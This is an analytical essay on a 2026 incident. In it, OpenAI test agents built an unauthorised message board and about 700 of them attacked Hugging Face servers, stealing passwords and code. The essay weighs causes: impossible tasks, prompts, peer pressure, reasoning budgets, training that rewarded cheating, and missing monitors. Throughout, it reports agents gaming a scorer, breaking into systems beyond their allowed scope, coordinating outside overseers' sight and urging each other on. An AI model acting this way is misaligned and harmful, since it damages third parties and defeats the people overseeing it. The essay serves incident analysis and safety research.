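Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August 2026. One is a technical report by OpenAI, and the other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the latter with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

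### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into a program through one specified weakness. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they shared a server that supplied software packages. On 8 July, some of them began using that server as a message board.

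METR estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents ran commands on 41 of its servers and took passwords and private code. About 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would read the records of their work and reject such flags. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check those records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

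### What the investigators could test

OpenAI had shut down the research model and restricted access to it, so METR's investigators could not query it or re-run it with a changed input. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which showed what the agents had read and written. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and warn that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

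The evidence for each suspected cause therefore varies in kind:

| Suspected cause | Alternative in the comparison | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Tasks that some model had solved | Counts from the message board |
| System prompt | The setup of a customer product | New runs in a later test |
| Other agents' messages | The board before a breakthrough | Timing |
| Reasoning budget | Smaller budgets in the same test | Rates at different budgets |
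| Training | Earlier stages of a training run | Trends |
| Missing safeguards | Safeguards used elsewhere or added later | Checks on recorded runs |

### Impossible tasks

OpenAI found that no model had ever answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks correctly. These are only 22% of the tasks, yet they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted distinct tasks, each unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as each solved one:

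(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

If it counted every mention, a few popular tasks could account for much of the difference.

The ratio measures an association. It compares two groups of tasks that may differ in many ways, and nobody replaced an agent's impossible task with a solvable one. An agent that solves its task can stop, whereas one that can't solve it keeps working and has more time to find the board and more reason to ask for help. To isolate the effect of impossibility, researchers could give similar agents solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task, with the same budget and the same access to the board.

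The unsolved tasks also don't match the impossible ones exactly. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. If the same share applies to the 898 tasks, roughly 270 to 360 of them are impossible. Only about 200 went unsolved, so models must have given correct answers to at least 70 impossible tasks. This may be because OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, however the agent had obtained it. With impossible tasks among the 700 "solved" ones, the ratio would not cleanly compare possible and impossible tasks.

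Impossible tasks may better explain why agents reached the board than why they joined the attack. METR counted 533 agents that were already active on the board when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined.

We could also compare the impossible task with a solvable one, or with the same impossible task plus permission to report that it can't be done. The first comparison draws attention to the people who built the test, and the second to those who trained and instructed the agents. The second is more useful for prevention, because testers can't always tell in advance which tasks are impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, similarly describes the problem as difficult tasks "without a safe exit".

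### The system prompt

After the attack, OpenAI built a new test of how often models compromise systems outside their task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall more than 100-fold when the agents had the system prompt and surrounding software of a customer product, rather than the short, generic prompts that OpenAI uses to test research models. (OpenAI names the product as ChatGPT in one place and as Codex, its coding agent, in another.)

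This is better evidence than the ratio of 47, because OpenAI changed the suspected cause and ran agents again. If the same fall applied to the July attack, the probability of necessity for the short prompt would be at least 0.99. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so we can't tell how much the wording mattered. OpenAI also doesn't name the model it tested, and it had stopped running the main research model by 25 July.

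Even if the customer setup made each agent 100 times less likely to find a way out and share it, an attack might still have happened. If 20,000 agents take the test and one in 100 would do this with the short prompt, we would expect 200 such agents with that prompt and two with the customer setup. The chance of at least one would still be about 86%, and one may be enough if the others follow.

The size of the prompt's effect also depends on the reference class. The effect is very large compared with customer products but almost zero compared with other research tests, because short prompts are ordinary in those tests.

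The comparison with customer products is useful to customers who want to know whether the product they use might do the same thing. Research tests are the better comparison class for explaining the July attack. The main model was never meant for customers, so it has no ordinary customer sessions to draw a prompt from, and anyone trying to prevent another attack has to make research tests safe.

But within that class, a short prompt is a constant hazard that the typical baseline can't detect. A more useful baseline is the prompt a careful tester would have written. OpenAI had a good reason to turn off filters that block hacking, since they would have spoiled a test of hacking, but it could have included an instruction to leave other companies' systems alone without spoiling the test. We don't know how much that instruction would have helped, and outsiders can't test it by adding it to the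 original prompt, because OpenAI did not publish that prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### The instructions and the test

According to METR, all or nearly all of the attacking agents had started with an ExploitGym task. Its instructions were to use only the specified weakness, and included a claim that the agents would fail if they used any other method. So the agents had a clear limit, and they put enormous effort into getting around it. METR adds that they may also have treated requests from other agents on the board as instructions.

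At OpenAI's request, METR also considered whether the test itself had contributed. Its answer is a chain of events:

1. Impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat.
2. The tasks involved existing software, so agents often thought of downloading other versions of it, which drew them to the shared server.
3. There they found the message board.
4. Tens of thousands of agents had started at once, and some could run for days, so those on the board could take on large projects together.

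The agents had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts.

Each part of this account implies a comparison with a different test: one with solvable tasks, one with tasks that don't involve software, one with fewer agents, or one with secret scoring rules. METR found the chain by reading transcripts, so it is good evidence of how the attack developed but not of how often one of these other tests would have led to an attack.

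The agents' mistake about the scorer shows how a minimal edit can mislead. One more sentence in the instructions, stating that the scorer checked only the flag, might have prevented much of the attack. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and for about 60% the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer. But the extra sentence would have invited every agent to submit a flag it had not earned, which would have made the test worthless, so it would be a mistake to blame whoever left it out.

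Removing the research paper might have changed little, because the instructions also claimed that other methods would fail. Either text alone may have been enough to keep the agents believing this, like either of the two false approvals in the invoice case.

### Messages from other agents

On the morning of 11 July, one agent showed that it could read private data from a Hugging Face server. According to METR, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. The timing suggests that messages about the breakthrough mattered, but those messages both gave other agents useful information and put pressure on them to join.

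An investigator could separate the effects of the information and the pressure by using different baselines. An empty board removes both, while a board that reports the same discovery without requests or assignments removes only the pressure. In METR's sample of 100 agents, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents (many gave several reasons). This suggests that the information mattered more, but these are the agents' own stated reasons, and METR had no time to check the classifications carefully. In the experiments with Kimi K2.5, the model's stated reasons were a poor guide to what changed its behaviour.

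Some single messages would be good candidates to delete in a re-run. For example, OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that it should not, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

Other messages restrained agents. One agent had found email credentials and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped the idea. Deleting every message would therefore remove some restraint along with the encouragement, and the measured effect would be the difference between the two.

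The answer also depends on whether we imagine an empty message board for one agent or for all of them. If only one of the 700 attackers had seen an empty board, it might not have joined, but the attack would probably have gone ahead without it. Emptying the board for everyone tests whether the attack depended on the messages. OpenAI did this by accident on 6 July, when it rebuilt the server after an outage and wiped an earlier message board. The agents had a new one by 8 July. Deleting old messages wasn't enough while agents could still write new ones.

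### Reasoning budget

OpenAI gave the agents different reasoning budgets, some far larger than its customers can use, and found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to take part in the message board. Because OpenAI set the budgets, this comparison is closer to an experiment than the one between solved and unsolved tasks, provided agents with different budgets had similar tasks.

The useful comparison is with a smaller budget, because an agent with no budget can't reason and so can't attack anyone. If the results differ, it might be because a larger budget makes an agent more willing to break rules, or just because it gives the agent more time to find the board. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of finding the board in each hour. Its chance is about 10% over 5 hours and 64% over 50 hours, although it behaves the same way in any given hour. To tell these explanations apart, investigators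 would need to compare rates per hour of work as well as per agent.

The budget and the impossible tasks probably also interact. A large budget makes little difference if the agent solves its task in an hour, and an agent that must stop after an hour has little chance to cause trouble even if its task is impossible. Investigators would need the rates for all four combinations before they could say much about either cause.

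### Training history

OpenAI had trained the main research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Some of its training happened while agents had the earlier message board and unintended internet access. This may help explain why a new board appeared so quickly after the rebuild.

OpenAI searched past training runs for similar behaviour. In a run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the computer systems around them, and serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded such conduct. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward.

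These trends come from comparing later stages of training with earlier ones. They are good evidence that the behaviour existed before the July test, but weaker evidence that the rewards for cheating caused the attack, because other things also change as a model trains. The best test would be to train a second copy of the model without those rewards and run both on ExploitGym. Running ExploitGym on saved earlier versions of the same model would take much less compute.

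The research model can also be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR received 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol that mentioned the main message board. If 95% of the 700 attackers ran on the research model and 5% on Sol, then about 62% of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29% of Sol's. These figures are rough, and the two groups may have had different budgets or arrived at different times. They suggest that the research model was more prone to join, but also that its particular training can't fully explain why agents joined.

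After OpenAI released an early timeline, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) suspected that the events during training were key to what went wrong. METR could not investigate this because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose.

### Missing safeguards

OpenAI argues that safeguards it uses elsewhere would have caught the attack. It ran its automatic reviewer on records of the incident, and the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. OpenAI also believes that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

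The claim about monitoring may rely on hindsight. OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods specifically to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the July records doesn't show what a monitor built before July would have found.

An alert also has no effect unless someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board to move through the network, but decided that the test did not need to stop. After the server failed in early July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The company made repairs and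 resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand its significance.

Adding one more alarm to this history might have changed nothing, just as referring the refund to a careless reviewer would not have stopped the payment. A fair comparison must specify how the staff would have responded to the alarm. If they had stopped the test after the same alarm on 27 June, the July attack probably would not have happened as it did.

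Whether staff should have intervened depends on what their duties were. Under the typical baseline, the lack of safeguards is not to blame, because research tests often ran with fewer safeguards than customer products. OpenAI's own design is a better standard, since it required agents in this test to be isolated, and staff had seen that they were not. But OpenAI is only now writing rules on which behaviour staff must report to senior people and what must happen next. If no such rule existed in June, the on-call staff may not have broken any rule, and the stronger criticism is of whoever should have written one. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

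### "A rare and unexpected confluence of events"

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": the impossible tasks, the models' persistence, and messages that led models away from their goal. Whether the behaviour was rare depends on which agents we count. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so we assume 20,000 in the first row below.

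| Reference class | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents launched | 3.5% |
| Agents that used the message board | 58% |
| Agents already active on the board when the attack began | Over 90% |

The rate among customer sessions may be close to zero. The attack was unusual compared with customer sessions and with all test runs, but joining it was normal for an agent on the board.

The word "confluence" also suggests that separate events happened to coincide. If each of the three conditions is present in 10% of runs and they are independent, all three occur together in only 0.1% of runs. But OpenAI had trained persistence into the main model, so we should expect it in nearly every run. OpenAI also found that difficult tasks were a significant factor in leading agents to the board. If every agent is persistent, 10% have impossible tasks, and half of those find the board, the three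 conditions occur together in 5% of runs, 50 times as often.

None of the three was new in July. OpenAI admits that it can't ensure every training task is solvable, and agents had been leaving messages for one another since May. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models generally tended to create unauthorised message boards. It is therefore hard to call the combination unexpected, except that the people who could have stopped the test did not know enough to expect it.

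OpenAI's summary instead explains the incident by four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating to gain rewards, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. This account fits the evidence from training better, because these patterns could recur in a test that looks nothing like ExploitGym.

Incidents outside this test also make it harder to treat the July attack as a freak event, though they don't show how often models behave this way. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* notes that, a day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, it had published a report on another of its models misbehaving during ordinary internal use.

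METR had wanted investigators to look into this. On 28 July, it published proposals for how independent researchers could study a model's tendencies after an incident. Six of the seven questions in its agreement with OpenAI closely resemble questions from that post: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. The seventh, about the test's contribution, was OpenAI's addition. The agreement left out three of METR's proposed topics:

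- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it.

A commenter on an online copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that the team was too small and its scope far too narrow, and asked why nobody independent was investigating the agents' other break-ins. The objection is fair as far as causes are concerned. The agreed questions let METR describe the attack in great detail and consider whether the test, ExploitGym, had contributed, but not whether training had, so METR couldn't compare the two main possible causes.

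Answering the omitted question about a broader pattern would show whether "rare" is accurate. OpenAI has already searched millions of runs for signs of misbehaviour, so it could publish side by side the rates of unauthorised communication and break-in attempts in training, research tests and customer products.
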